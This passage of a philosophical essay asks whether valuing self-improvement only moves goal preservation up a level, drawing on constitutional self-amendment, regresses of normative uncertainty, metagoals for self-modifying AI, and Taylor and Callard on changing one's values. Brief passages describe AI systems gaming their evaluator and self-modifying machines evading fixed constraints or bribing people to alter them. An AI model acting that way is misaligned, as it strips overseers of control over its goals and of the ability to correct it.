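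An inductive method also covers more cases than a person's criterion of improvement, and this difference matters more for people who grow. As Elga describes it, an inductive method contains an answer for every possible course of experience, which is why M already included an instruction for lightning followed by a rainbow. A person's criterion has large gaps. When the girl's conscience told her to think more about what happens to other people, it still gave no guidance on most of the choices she would later face, so her new standard could not conflict with her old one on those choices.

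The two standards still conflict in places. Her conscience may have forbidden all lying, while her new standard requires a lie to protect someone. She does not have to obey both, because she no longer judges by the old standard. But she adopted the new standard because the old one required it. It may seem odd that she can rely on the old standard's authority for that change and ignore it on lying. Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and logician, found the same oddity in constitutions.

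### Ross's puzzle

Most constitutions include a clause on how to amend them. In 1969 Ross asked whether people could use such a clause to amend the clause itself. The philosopher Peter Suber wrote a book about this puzzle and summarised it in a paper, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990). The chapter *Self-Application* sets out Ross's reasoning as a short inference. Suppose an amendment currently needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, and someone proposes lowering this to two-thirds.

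1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it. (This is the present clause.)
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified the new clause. (This is a fact that an official can certify.)
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.

If there are fifty states, an amendment that thirty-five of them ratify is invalid by line 1 and valid by line 3, so the conclusion contradicts a premise. In a valid inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but here line 3 must be false if line 1 is true. Ross concluded that a clause cannot authorize a replacement that conflicts with it.

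Ross rejected the natural reply that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Separating them in time keeps anyone from being subject to two conflicting laws at once, but the new clause is still supposed to get its authority from the old one by inference, and that inference is still invalid. Suber, in *Conclusions and Explorations*, agrees that the reply fails for anyone who thinks valid law must follow logically from earlier law.

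We may be able to remove the contradiction by writing the dates into the inference, so that line 1 is about Monday and line 3 is about Tuesday onwards. On Tuesday it is still true that the old clause was in force on Monday, which is consistent with line 3. But line 3 now follows only if we add a premise that neither clause contains, that what an authority validly enacts on Monday is still law on Tuesday, when that authority has gone.

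In Ross's own solution, an unwritten rule stands behind the written clause. It requires people to obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority "points out a successor", then to obey the successor until it points out another, and so on indefinitely. The written clause can change because the unwritten rule ranks above it. But no rule ranks above the unwritten one, and Ross held that no rule can authorise a change to itself, so the unwritten rule cannot change.

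Ross's rule becomes the relocation charge if we replace "authority" with "standard". The agent judges by its current standard until that standard approves a successor, then judges by the successor, and never gives up this rule of succession. Unlike the larger rule about lightning, the rule of succession doesn't list the changes in advance, so it can cover changes that nobody has planned. The girl could have held it as a child, long before she knew which standards it would lead her to adopt.

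If an agent's current standards must approve any new ones, some changes are ruled out. The man with the head injury broke this rule, because while he was still kind, he never approved of becoming cruel. But the rule puts almost no limit on where an agent ends up. The auditor, for example, followed it at every step from honesty to loyalty.

Some people seem to value something like Ross's rule. A woman who wants to be more generous might refuse a hypnotist's offer to make her so, because she wants any change in her values to come through her own judgement. She would have a reason to protect this preference, so valuing growth would only move goal preservation up a level in her case. Another woman who wants to be more generous might gladly accept the offer. Even if she usually changes her values only after reflection, that does not show that she is following Ross's rule.

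Suber makes much the same complaint about Ross in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*. He argues that wanting to avoid a contradiction may be a good reason to make a law but is no reason to believe that the law already exists, and he cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that hunger is not bread. Similarly, it might be convenient for the theory of growth if every agent had an unchanging rule of succession, but we would still have to find that rule in each agent.

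### Legislating and accepting

Suber reports that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that legislators who introduce a new law are exercising a power, not making a deduction. Similarly, a couple's marriage exists because of what they did at the ceremony, not because they deduced it from their country's marriage laws. If lawmaking is like this, a conflict between the old clause and the new one does not invalidate anything.

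The girl's change of standard can work in the same way. She judges by her conscience that adopting the new standard would be good, and then she adopts it. Her judgement gives her a reason to adopt the new standard, but that standard need not follow logically from the old one.

Ross also argued that a law cannot meaningfully refer to itself. He had in mind sentences like "This statement is false". If we ask which statement is false, we get the same sentence back, and we can repeat the question forever without reaching anything definite. Hart called this an "asymptotic stutter". But Hart pointed out that a clause forbidding any amendment to a section, including the clause itself, is also about the rest of the section, so it has a definite meaning before we ask whether it covers itself. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right.

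Hart's reply also defends growth values. If a woman wants all her values to improve, including her wish for improvement, that wish is about her honesty and her love of comfort as well as itself. A value whose only object was its own improvement would be much more puzzling, since nothing in it would indicate what counts as an improvement.

Suber builds on Hart in what he calls the acceptance model of law, which holds that all law ultimately gets its authority from the acceptance of the people it governs and from what officials do in practice. Acceptance requires so little that people can accept laws they know nothing about. He compares a constitution to a contract with a clause that forbids changes. The parties can strike out that clause if they both agree, because the contract gets its force from their agreement rather than its wording.

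The model allows two answers to Ross. The new clause may get its authority directly from acceptance, in which case the old clause did not authorise its own replacement. Or people may accept that the old clause did authorise it, even though this is a contradiction, and the contradiction does no harm. Suber prefers the second answer because he thinks it is closer to what happens. By his count in 1990, 47 of the 50 US states had used their amendment clauses to amend those same clauses. He notes that no court had struck down any of these amendments, and no scholar except Ross had called one contradictory.

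The count is strong evidence that self-amendment is lawful, but weaker evidence against the unwritten rule, since Ross could say that the legislators in all 47 states relied on the rule without realising it. Suber has a better argument, which is against the view behind Ross's puzzle that every valid law must follow from an earlier valid law. Suber argues that each law would then need an infinite series of earlier laws, which no law has. A legislature could also never make a new law, because everything it could validly enact would already follow from existing laws. Some law must therefore get its authority from something other than law. If so, we don't need an unchangeable rule at the top to explain how the others can change.

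### Acceptance in one person

It is less clear what it means for a single agent to accept a standard. If acceptance were a further desire, to judge by this standard rather than that one, we could ask what gave that desire its authority, and Watson's regress would begin again. Suber's emphasis on practice suggests a better answer, that a person accepts a standard if she uses it to make plans and to praise and blame people, including herself. She can announce a standard without accepting it, just as a legislature can pass a statute that no court enforces. For example, a man might resolve on New Year's Day to judge people by their kindness, but notice in March that he still admires whoever is richest.

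On this account, an agent can replace all its standards, one after another, without a higher standard to license the changes. We should still expect considerable continuity. Suber observes that people are much less likely to accept a new amendment clause if its supporters ignored the procedure in the old one, which he regards as a fact about what people accept, not a requirement of logic. Similarly, most of us more readily adopt a standard that our old one recommended than one we acquired during a fever. People sometimes depart from this tendency, as when someone falls in love and begins to care about things his old standards gave no weight, and they do not always feel that they have broken a rule. The tendency is therefore not an unchangeable rule of succession, though an observer might mistake it for one.

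Acceptance can make a standard a person's own, but, like Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, it does not make the standard good. Suber notes that Hart's theory is about which laws are valid, not which are legitimate, and a tyrant can make valid law if people accept him as their lawmaker.

### Power over one's own power

An agent that can replace its standards may or may not be able to give up that ability. Suber borrows a distinction from Hart's discussion of parliaments with unlimited power. A parliament with continuing power can make any law at any time except one that permanently limits this power, while a parliament with self-embracing power can make any law, including one that permanently ends its own power. Shakespeare's Richard II claims self-embracing power when he gives away his crown. John Stuart Mill thought of freedom as a continuing power, since he denied that anyone is free to give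 up his freedom.

People who value growth could have either kind of power over their values. Someone with continuing power can revise any value except her readiness to revise. The relocation charge is partly right about her, because that readiness is fixed by definition, but it is an openness to change rather than a view of which changes are good. Someone with self-embracing power can revise that readiness too. She might become convinced that the best life is in a religious order whose members promise never again to question its rule, and regard this promise as her last improvement.

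She may have good reason not to make the promise. If she expects to find more faults in her values, she will want to be able to correct them, and she may guard that ability as carefully as the chess robot guards its love of chess. But if she became convinced that the order's rule had no faults, she would no longer have this reason to refuse.

Suber doubts that a people can bind itself permanently. If law depends on acceptance, a later generation can stop accepting an "unchangeable" clause and repeal it. The clause may last forever, but only because nobody overturns it. The woman's promise is often similar, since she may find after ten years that she no longer accepts it. But a people keeps gaining members who had no part in the original decision. If life in the order destroyed the woman's capacity for doubt, she would have no later generation to release her.

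## Leaving every level open to revision

A person who can revise any of her values, even her readiness to revise them, still needs a way to decide when to do so. If she is unsure about that too, she seems to need a method for handling her uncertainty, and then a way to judge that method. Several writers have tried to show that an agent can doubt every level and still reach definite conclusions. Something usually stays fixed in their proposals, but the objection that goal preservation has only moved up a level also requires the agent to have a reason to protect what stays fixed.

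### A rule that half-doubts itself

Christensen describes Connie, who holds the conciliatory view that equally able people who disagree should each move halfway towards the other. She meets Steadman, a philosopher she respects, who thinks such people should keep their original opinions. If both begin completely certain of their views, Connie's own rule requires her to lower her confidence in it from 1 to 0.5.

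She now thinks Steadman's view has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and on his view she should have stayed at 1. It seems natural to average what the two views recommend, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. But at 0.75 she trusts her own rule more than before, so she should have conceded more. Repeating this with each new weight gives 0.625, then 0.6875, then about 0.656. She overshoots each time, but by half as much as the time before.

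The series is heading for the stable level of confidence that Weiner calculated. If *x* is a level of confidence that Connie can keep, then averaging must give *x* back:

*x* = 0.5*x* + (1 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 2/3. This is a fixed point, meaning that revision leaves it unchanged. Connie can doubt her rule, let that doubt affect how far she follows it, and still reach a stable state.

In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) argues that Connie's confidence in her rule can settle only at 0. After her first concession, her confidence is 0.5 and Steadman's is unchanged, so they still disagree. Her rule then requires her to go halfway again, to 0.25, and so on until she has given up the rule altogether. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, replies that Connie has learned nothing new since her first concession. Someone who reads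 the same newspaper twice should not change her mind twice. This seems right, and Weintraub adds that Connie is in a better position if she starts less certain, as most philosophers should. If she begins at 0.8 and Steadman is sure she is wrong, Weiner's method takes her to about 0.57, so she still thinks her rule is more likely right than wrong.

Christensen has a different worry. The more likely Connie thinks her rule is to be correct, the more weight she gives to its recommendation that she be less confident in it. She has to think, "My rule is probably right, so I shouldn't be too sure of it." Weintraub considers this odd but harmless, since a rule about disagreements naturally covers disagreements about the rule itself. It lowers Connie's confidence only because someone she respects rejects it.

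That explains the source of the oddity, but it does not show that Connie ought to average. Her rule alone would leave her at 0.5, so the fixed part of Weiner's solution is averaging, which she never doubts. But she need not value it. She presumably wants to be right about disagreement and averages because it seems a sensible way to handle uncertainty. If someone showed her a better way, she could switch without regret.

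Reaching a stable set of values also doesn't show that they are good ones. Weatherson imagines being slightly overconfident about baseball. Whenever he gives a team an 80% chance of winning, the right figure is about 78%. If he moves to 78%, the same correction applies again, and he has to go lower. The only figures that need no correction are 0%, 50% and 100%. But if the home team is much stronger, and stronger teams usually but not always win, he should not choose any of these. Similarly, someone might revise her values until her way of revising them recommends no further change, and still have poor values.

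### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Connie could begin to doubt averaging as well. She would then have to weigh it against other ways of handling uncertainty, and she might doubt her way of weighing them. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* examines this regress for people unsure what they ought to do. A woman who cannot decide whether her family or strangers should come first might follow the moral view she finds most likely, or she might also consider how much is at stake according to each view. If she is unsure which method is right, she seems to need another method for choosing between them.

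Trammell, whose result Tarsney discusses, showed that such a hierarchy can have no top and still give a definite answer. In one example, an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A neutral method values it at the average, 0.5. A cautious method takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which is 0.25. Someone who finds the two methods equally plausible is unsure whether the act is worth 0.5 or 0.25, and she can apply both methods again to that uncertainty.

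| Level | Neutral method | Cautious method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.004 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach 1/3. She can value the act at 1/3 without deciding which method is correct.

The result requires that she take only finitely many methods seriously at each level. Every method must score every act on the same scale. If an act's value is uncertain, each method must score it strictly between the lowest and highest values it might have, such as 0.25 and 0.5. To get an answer by going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, she must also hold the same opinions about methods at every level, and her methods must respond smoothly to small changes in the scores. Otherwise she may have to continue to levels beyond all the finite ones.

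The need for compromise is the most troublesome condition. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. At every level, the woman is 99% confident in the neutral method and 1% confident in a method that values an act at its worst possible score. The neutral method values the act at 0.99 on the first level, 0.99<sup>2</sup> on the second and 0.99<sup>3</sup> on the third. By the sixty-ninth level the value is below a half, and it keeps falling towards 0, so a method that she thinks is almost certainly wrong determines the result. If she also gives a little credence to valuing acts at their best possible score, the possible values still range from 0 to 1 at every level, and she gets no answer.

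Tarsney objects that serious proposals break these conditions. For example, following the moral view one finds most likely means using only that view's score rather than a compromise among all the scores. A person with unlimited reasoning ability should probably also take infinitely many methods seriously. Trammell concedes that people may rarely, if ever, be certain enough of the necessary assumptions.

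Still, Trammell comes closer than Weiner to leaving every level open, because no particular method has to be right. But all the methods the woman takes seriously must always allow compromise and share a scale. She could meet these conditions all her life without noticing them, simply because nobody persuaded her to take an uncompromising method seriously. If somebody did, she might lose her definite answers. She would have reason to guard against this if she valued such answers, but people who hope to improve often tolerate a good deal of indecision.

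### A norm that binds people who reject it

Tarsney thinks the regress shows that something must be held fixed. The argument concerns an idealised agent who can reason without limit but can still be unsure which norms are correct.

1. An agent may rationally choose an act only if some true norm permits the act and applies to that agent.
2. Suppose that a norm applies to people only if they believe it. An agent who takes seriously a rival norm that forbids the act then needs a higher norm to permit the act despite this uncertainty.
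3. Norms are hard to be sure of, so a rational agent will take some such rival seriously at every level.
4. A rational agent could therefore never rationally choose anything.

Since that is absurd, Tarsney rejects the supposition in the second step and concludes that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about it. A shorter argument for the same conclusion is that any general theory of rationality covers everyone, including people who reject it. A theory could avoid this only by making people's beliefs about what is rational for them infallible, and then it would be hard to say what those beliefs were about.

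Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, a norm that requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the paper's version, someone who is unsure should weigh each possible reason by its strength and by how likely it is to be a real reason. Suppose a woman must choose between staying at home with her parents and taking a job in a refugee camp. She is 60% confident in a view on which staying is better by 1 point, and 40% confident in a view on which leaving is better by 10. Staying scores 0.6 and leaving scores 4, so the principle requires her to leave. This holds even if she rejects the principle and thinks people should always follow the view they find most likely.

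This conclusion puts something unchanging at the top, which a defender of the relocation charge might welcome, but the woman does not accept the principle, so it is not one of her values. She also cannot protect it, because if it is true, nothing she does could make it false. It resembles C. S. Lewis's changeless good in this way.

She might still protect her disposition to act on her own judgement. She would probably refuse a drug that let her go on judging what was best but stopped her from doing it, because it would keep her from whatever she currently thinks worth doing. The chess robot would likewise refuse a drug that stopped it from playing the moves it thought best. This gives her a reason to stay capable of acting on her judgements, but no reason to keep making the same ones. The enkratic principle leaves her free to change her beliefs about what counts as improvement.

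### Passing the weight forward

An agent could also try to do without a top level by letting its future standards share in its present decisions. As an illustration, suppose an agent expects to judge by a new standard every year. It wants to know what some act is worth, and it decides that the act is worth whatever next year's standard will make it worth. Next year it will defer to the year after, and so on. If *V*<sub>0</sub> is the act's value this year and *V*<sub>1</sub> its value next year, the agent has only this to go on:

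*V*<sub>0</sub> = *V*<sub>1</sub> = *V*<sub>2</sub> = …

The act could be worth any amount, such as 6 every year or 600 every year, because each standard makes the act's value depend entirely on the next standard, and none sets a value itself.

The agent can get an answer if each standard keeps some of the weight. Suppose each keeps half of whatever weight reaches it and passes on the rest. This year's standard then has 1/2 of the weight, next year's 1/4, the one after that 1/8, and the shares add up to 1. If the successive standards score the act at 10, 4, 0, 0 and so on, it is worth

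1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 0 + … = 5 + 1 = 6.

Each standard is replaced by another, and none is final. The agent still reaches a definite answer because the halving rule stays the same as the standards change.

We might try to leave the rule open too, by letting each standard determine what share of the weight it keeps. This works if every standard keeps at least a tenth of what reaches it, for example, because the unused weight then shrinks towards zero. It can fail if the shares keep getting smaller. If this year's standard keeps 1/4 of the weight, the next keeps 1/9 of what reaches it, the next 1/16 and so on, then half of the original weight is passed forward forever and never counts towards anything. So we can drop the halving rule, but something must still ensure that the standards together use up all the weight.

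Whether the agent would defend the halving rule depends on why it uses it. It may halve the weight because it doesn't know whether its later standards will be wiser than its present one. If it learned that they would be much wiser, it might keep only a tenth each time, and the act would then be worth 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 instead of 6. Another agent might think that its present self and all its later selves together deserve equal shares, and might value this fairness for its own sake. It would calculate the same values as the first agent until someone proposed a different rule. It would then resist the change, even though it accepts every change of standard, which is goal preservation one level up.

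### A level that oversees itself

abramdemski (2020), in *Normativity*, an essay about machines that are to learn what people value, makes a more ambitious proposal. What a person should do depends on their goals and beliefs, and they may be unsure of both. They may also be unsure how to turn uncertain goals and beliefs into a decision. Whatever list of relevant considerations anyone draws up, someone can reasonably doubt how to use the list. abramdemski therefore wants a machine to learn at every level and to treat nothing it learns as final. Its teachers might tell it that people's values are what they would think after long reflection. They could then point out that people who reflect for too long may go mad, and go on to correct how the machine reasons about that problem.

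Another level could seemingly be added above even an endless series of levels. abramdemski tries to avoid this with an analogy from the mathematics of infinity. Placing an item after all the finite positions (first, second, third and so on) makes an ordering longer, but if we only count the items, adding one to an endless list does not increase their number. abramdemski hopes for a level that likewise gains nothing from another overseer above it, because it already oversees itself and everything below it. The analogy illustrates what such a level would be like, but does not show how to build one.

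In a comment on the essay, Bunthut objected that the proposal still needs a formal system in which to do this learning, and that the machine could not change its mind about that system's assumptions. If it could, Bunthut argued, nothing would limit it except what is physically possible, and it would be unclear in what sense it was still following any standard of rationality.

abramdemski accepted that there could be "a rigid learning system underlying it" and compared this to a programmable computer. The hardware never changes, but it places very few restrictions on the programs that people can run. Some learning systems are much less open. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data and favours the shortest, can learn an enormous range of patterns. But it has no way to learn that it should stop using Bayes' rule,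 the standard formula for updating probabilities, to compare them. abramdemski wants something between this and the bare computer.

This reply grants that something stays fixed, but hardware is a poor example of a value. A word processor does not try to preserve the chip it runs on, and people seldom think about their neurons when they reconsider how to live. We should be more suspicious of a fixed learning system if it is biased towards some values. Suppose it always made an agent favour whichever values were simplest to state. The agent would then drift towards simple values as reliably as if simplicity were its criterion of improvement. If this dismayed the agent, as it might, it would have a reason to change the learning system if it could, and no reason to defend it.

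In actual machines, a standard may stay fixed only because the machine cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an AI system that can rewrite both the part of itself that carries out tasks and the part that proposes the rewrites, but not the evaluator that scores its results. The designers imposed this limit partly to prevent the system from gaming the evaluator, a precaution they would not need if they could rely on the system to protect it. *Hyperagents* notes that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware or its objective. That may be true of people as well, but an agent's inability to change a standard does not show whether it would keep that standard if it could change it.

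A system that revises its own criterion may still depend on some criterion in doing so. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) calls such a revision blind if the system's internal representation of the criterion plays no part in causing it, as when a fever changes what someone admires. Even when the revision is not blind, anyone who evaluates it must use a criterion that was in force before, during or after the change. Every evaluation therefore relies on some criterion, but it need not be the same one for every revision.

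Another commenter preferred to compare people to the crew of Neurath's ship. abramdemski saw no conflict, because we can unroll the ship into an endless hierarchy in which each level describes how the level below gets repaired. A crew that merely works faster may make the ship worse, but laying out the levels lets the crew ask which ways of repairing it have turned out well. They will judge this by ideas that they may later repair too, so the hierarchy gives them more chances to notice a mistake but doesn't guarantee that they will.

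### Goals that change more and more slowly

The computer scientist Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects advanced machines to rewrite their own goals and doubts that anyone could stop them by making some part unchangeable. A machine's adaptable parts would find ways around the fixed part, or the machine would persuade or bribe somebody to alter it. Goertzel would instead give the machine a metagoal, a goal about how its goals change. In the simplest version, each change must be smaller than the one before by some factor *c*, which is less than 1:

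*d*(next goals, present goals) < *c* × *d*(present goals, previous goals)

Here *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. When *c* is 1/2, this is very close to what the auditor did when he halved his limit every year and so kept most of his honesty. Connie's series settles down for a similar reason, since each of her adjustments is half the size of the last. Goertzel only sketches the proofs, and he expects a real machine to settle less completely because random events will keep disturbing its goals. The result could also fail if there are rare catastrophes or if *d* doesn't capture some important kind of change.

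In the simplest version, the metagoal and the measure stay the same. In a second version, the metagoal can change too, as long as its changes also shrink by the factor *c*. In a third version, the machine can revise even the measure *d*, because a cleverer machine will probably find better ways to compare goals. It uses its current measure to check that its goals, its metagoal and the measure itself are changing by smaller and smaller amounts.

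The argument doesn't work without help from outside the machine. Suppose the auditor moves 0.1 of his weight from honesty to loyalty every year, but always sees last year's shift as large and the coming one as small. By his measure at the time, each change is less than half as big as the one before. His way of measuring also keeps changing, but he judges those changes by the same biased measure and finds them small too. He passes every test, yet in eight years he loses nearly all the weight he gave to honesty.

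To rule this out, Goertzel introduces a "super-metric", a single unchanging measure that covers goals, metagoals and measures together. If the changes shrink by this measure, they really do die away. But the super-metric is only a tool for analysing what the machine does. The machine does not use it, so it does not value or defend it, and may not know whether its changes are shrinking by that measure.

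The factor *c* must also stay fixed, or at least stay below some fixed number less than 1. Suppose the auditor begins with a step of 0.1 and lets the factor rise from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, and so on. Every step is still smaller than the last, but the steps are now 0.1 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. It grows so slowly that he needs 1,674 steps to shift 0.8 of his weight from honesty to loyalty.

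Unlike the super-metric, *c* is part of something the machine pursues. If *c* rose, the machine's goals would later change more than its present metagoal allows, so it has a reason to keep *c* where it is. The relocation charge fits this machine well, because the machine can give up any of its ordinary goals but tries to preserve the rate at which it gives them up.

In the versions described so far, the goals, the metagoal and the measure all eventually settle, apart from the effects of chance, so almost everything ends up fixed even though it all began open to revision. Goertzel also describes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which aim at a steady pace of change. Under these, the machine's goals may never settle and could drift anywhere, much as the auditor reversed his values by shifting them a steady 0.1 a year.

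None of these metagoals distinguishes a change for the better from a change for the worse, so an agent could adopt one without having a growth value. If the cult member adopted the simplest version, with *c* = 1/2 and a first step of 0.1 away from obedience, she would keep more than 0.7 of her weight on obedience for the rest of her life.

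## Seeking better values without a yardstick

Most proposals for leaving every level open give the agent something to calculate with, such as an average, a set of weights or a limit on the size of each change. People who come to care about something new rarely calculate anything. According to two philosophical accounts of how this happens, people can improve even their deepest values without measuring the change against a criterion they already hold. If either account is right, it counts against the relocation charge, because in these cases the agent has no higher-level criterion to protect.

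### Weighing desires and judging them

The first account comes from "Responsibility for Self" (1976), an essay by the philosopher Charles Taylor that Watson reprinted in his anthology. Taylor starts from Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their own desires, and he distinguishes two ways of doing it.

In weak evaluation, a person only works out how to satisfy his desires. If he is hungry but also wants to swim, he may put off lunch so that he can do both. Wanting something is enough to make it good, and he gives it up only if it happens to conflict with something he wants more. In strong evaluation, he judges the desires themselves as noble or base, brave or cowardly, deep or shallow. A soldier may refuse to run away because it would be cowardly, however much he wants to. Resisting such urges is part of what courage is, so his urge to run necessarily conflicts with it, whereas lunch only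 happens to conflict with a swim.

The auditor's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 show how much he cares about honesty and loyalty, but not why he values them. The woman of thirty hopes to become less *selfish*, and by using that word she already condemns some of her desires. Taylor thinks a person without this kind of vocabulary would be too shallow to be anyone's friend or lover.

### Choosing without reasons

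If strong evaluations came only from a person's own choice, nothing in her would have to stay fixed. The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre held a view like this. He thought people's values ultimately rest on a choice they make for no reason, because this choice gives them their first reasons. Taylor calls it "radical choice".

Sartre describes a young man in occupied France who must either join the Resistance or stay with his ailing mother, who may die of grief if he leaves. Sartre thinks no reasoning can settle the matter, so the young man simply has to choose. Taylor grants that he may have to choose this way, but thinks the example counts against Sartre. The young man suffers because his mother and the Resistance both have moral claims on him that he did not create by choosing. If he had created them, he could also give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice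 cream, and he could end his real dilemma at any moment by cancelling one of the claims.

Taylor then imagines a son whose only alternative to nursing his mother is a holiday on the Riviera. Plainly he ought to stay, and on Sartre's view this "ought" must come from his choice. But if he realizes that he owes it to her, he is recognizing an obligation, not choosing one. If he feels the pull of each option and follows the stronger, he is only weighing desires, and the "duty" he arrives at is a preference. If he acts without consulting anything, it is hard to see why we should call that a choice.

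A defender of Sartre could answer that the claims on the young man come from choices he made long ago and still lives by. But then the young man could release himself by choosing again, which he seems unable to do. Radical choice would also be of little use to anyone who values growth, because it would leave all her values open to change but give her no grounds for calling the new ones better.

### Words that change what they describe

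Taylor proposes that people's strong evaluations are articulations rather than choices. They are attempts to put into words a sense of what matters that is at first confused and half formed. Calling a table brown doesn't change the table, but articulating a sense of what matters changes that sense, because people's feelings depend partly on how they understand those feelings.

Taylor describes a man who is trying to give up cream cakes. At first he sees this as a struggle between dignity and degradation. Then someone persuades him that his shame is left over from a childhood fear of punishment, and that the real issues are his cholesterol and how much he will enjoy life if he stays well. He still wants to give up the cakes, but this is a different desire. He is no longer trying to respect himself, and when he gives in he has only been imprudent.

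The new description may be right, and the shame may have been a hang-up. Or he may have lost his nerve and started talking about cholesterol to avoid asking what sort of person he was becoming. Taylor thinks one description can be more truthful than another even though each reshapes the feelings it is about. In *Moral Articulacy*, Scripter (2013) complains that Taylor leaves the idea of articulation badly under-explained. The complaint has some force here, because if accepting a description changes the desire, it is unclear what the description had to match to be truthful.

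People mostly evaluate things in terms they do not question. A traveller who wonders whether it would be honest to smuggle a radio through customs takes the term "honest" for granted. In what Taylor calls radical re-evaluation, she questions her most basic terms and treats every formulation of what matters as open to revision. She has "no metalanguage", or set of terms outside the dispute, for judging between rival accounts of herself. If she had one, she would be taking it for granted, and the re-evaluation would not be radical.

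She has to use the words she has while paying attention to what they were meant to express. She will probably start with a particular case where her principles recommend something that worries her. Taylor compares this to work on a philosophical problem, which often begins with a question the philosopher knows is badly put. As she struggles with it, its terms change, and if all goes well she ends up answering a question she could not have framed at the start. The alternative is to insist on the original terms, as a utilitarian does if he settles every issue by calculation and never asks whether he should be a utilitarian.

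The woman brought up on self-denial might go through something similar. She first asks whether she denies herself too much or too little. Then, while wondering why her family finds her so difficult, she notices that she never lets anyone do anything for her. She ends up asking whether she knows how to accept kindness, which is not a question about how much to deny herself.

### What Taylor's inquirer holds on to

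Taylor thinks that an inquirer without a yardstick is still constrained by what he calls "my deepest unstructured sense of what is important". A defender of the relocation charge will say that this sense is itself the yardstick, since the inquirer tries to be faithful to it throughout.

But the inquirer's sense of what matters does not stay the same. Each attempt to express it alters it, and Taylor says that she is in a way questioning it too. This brings back C. S. Lewis's worry about a train that can never get nearer to a moving terminus. She can partly meet the worry, because her sense of what matters needs to stay the same only until she notices that one description fits it better than another. The sense that guides her next revision may be different, partly because of the words she has just found, so she has a standard for each revision but may not have the same one throughout. A long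 series of faithful steps could therefore still take her as far from where she began as the auditor's small ones took him.

She may also have reason to defend parts of it. Taylor thinks some evaluations are so central to who a person is that she would break down without them. He expects people to resist changing these, but he counts this resistance as an obstacle to seeing clearly, along with the pain of uncertainty and the ease of borrowing popular formulas.

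She would most clearly protect her sensitivity to what matters, much as people protect their eyesight without having any view about what they will see. The comparison isn't perfect. People can check their eyesight against a ruler, but they have no such check for a sense of what matters, and that sense comes with leanings, many of them from childhood. When she protects the sense, she also protects those leanings for as long as she has them.

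### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Taylor's inquirer tries to express something she already feels. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) writes about people who set out to care about something that hardly moves them yet.

Callard's main example of what she calls an aspirant is a student in a music appreciation class who does not yet love music. The student arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a film instead, and pinches herself during the performance to stay awake. A music lover would not need to do this. The student also differs from a classmate who only wants a good grade, because she would reject any shortcut that earned her the grade without bringing her closer to music.

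If someone asks the student why she is listening to a symphony, she has no satisfying answer. She would be pretending to a greater love of music than she has if she said it was valuable in itself, and she would sound like her classmate if she said she wanted a good grade. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) introduced a new kind of reason for such cases, called a proleptic reason. It has one side that appeals to the student as she is now, such as the grade, and another that she will fully understand only later. She knows that her appreciation of music is defective, and she acts to improve it.

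Callard distinguishes this from having a vague plan. A man who wants an entertaining evening, but has not decided what kind, still knows why he is finishing his work early. The student does not really know why she is taking the class, so she does not really know why she is buying a bus pass to get there either.

A person cannot acquire a value just by approving of it. Callard points out that people who ask whether one of their own values is worth having will tend to say yes, because they already hold it. They can ask instead whether someone without that value should adopt it, but then the answer is about that other person. Checking one's values for consistency does not help much either. A feminist may conclude that she ought to care about political activism and still not care about it.

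Callard uses aspiration to answer a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson.

1. A person's new value either follows from values she already has or does not.
2. If it follows, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was.
3. If it does not follow, it came to her by accident or from outside. She has changed, but she has not changed herself.

The second line of argument resembles the charge that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level. Suppose a man hates opera but loves his wife, who wants company there, so he sets out to like it. If he does this because he loves her more than he hates opera, he is acting on a value he already had. If neither feeling was stronger and he acted on a whim, he acquired his new taste by luck. Sartre's young man does not escape this dilemma by choosing. If he devotes his life to his mother, he develops a love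 he already had, and we can ask where that love came from.

Callard replies that the dilemma rests on a mistaken assumption, that the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. In aspiration, the later self sets the standard. The student hopes that the music lover she is trying to become would approve of her, rather than approving of that person in advance, and she regards herself as an imperfect version of that person. The two selves are connected, so the change is not an accident, but the new value does not derive from the old ones. This does not require the future to cause the past, because the student's present desires get her to class in the ordinary way. Her later appreciation of music is only the standard for judging whether those desires and efforts were on the right track.

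This also suggests an answer to the claim that the crew of Neurath's ship can never change their minds about what a ship is for. Callard notes that they need not replace each plank with a similar one. They might turn a rowing boat into a trireme, or even an aeroplane, without setting foot on land. An aeroplane has a different purpose from a boat. It is less clear how sailors who had known only boats would tell whether the wings were any good.

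### Whether the aspirant keeps a criterion

The student does practise something like goal preservation, because she has to guard her project against television, naps and people who tell her that classical music is not for her. Her target may also stay the same from the first class to the last, if that target is the value of music.

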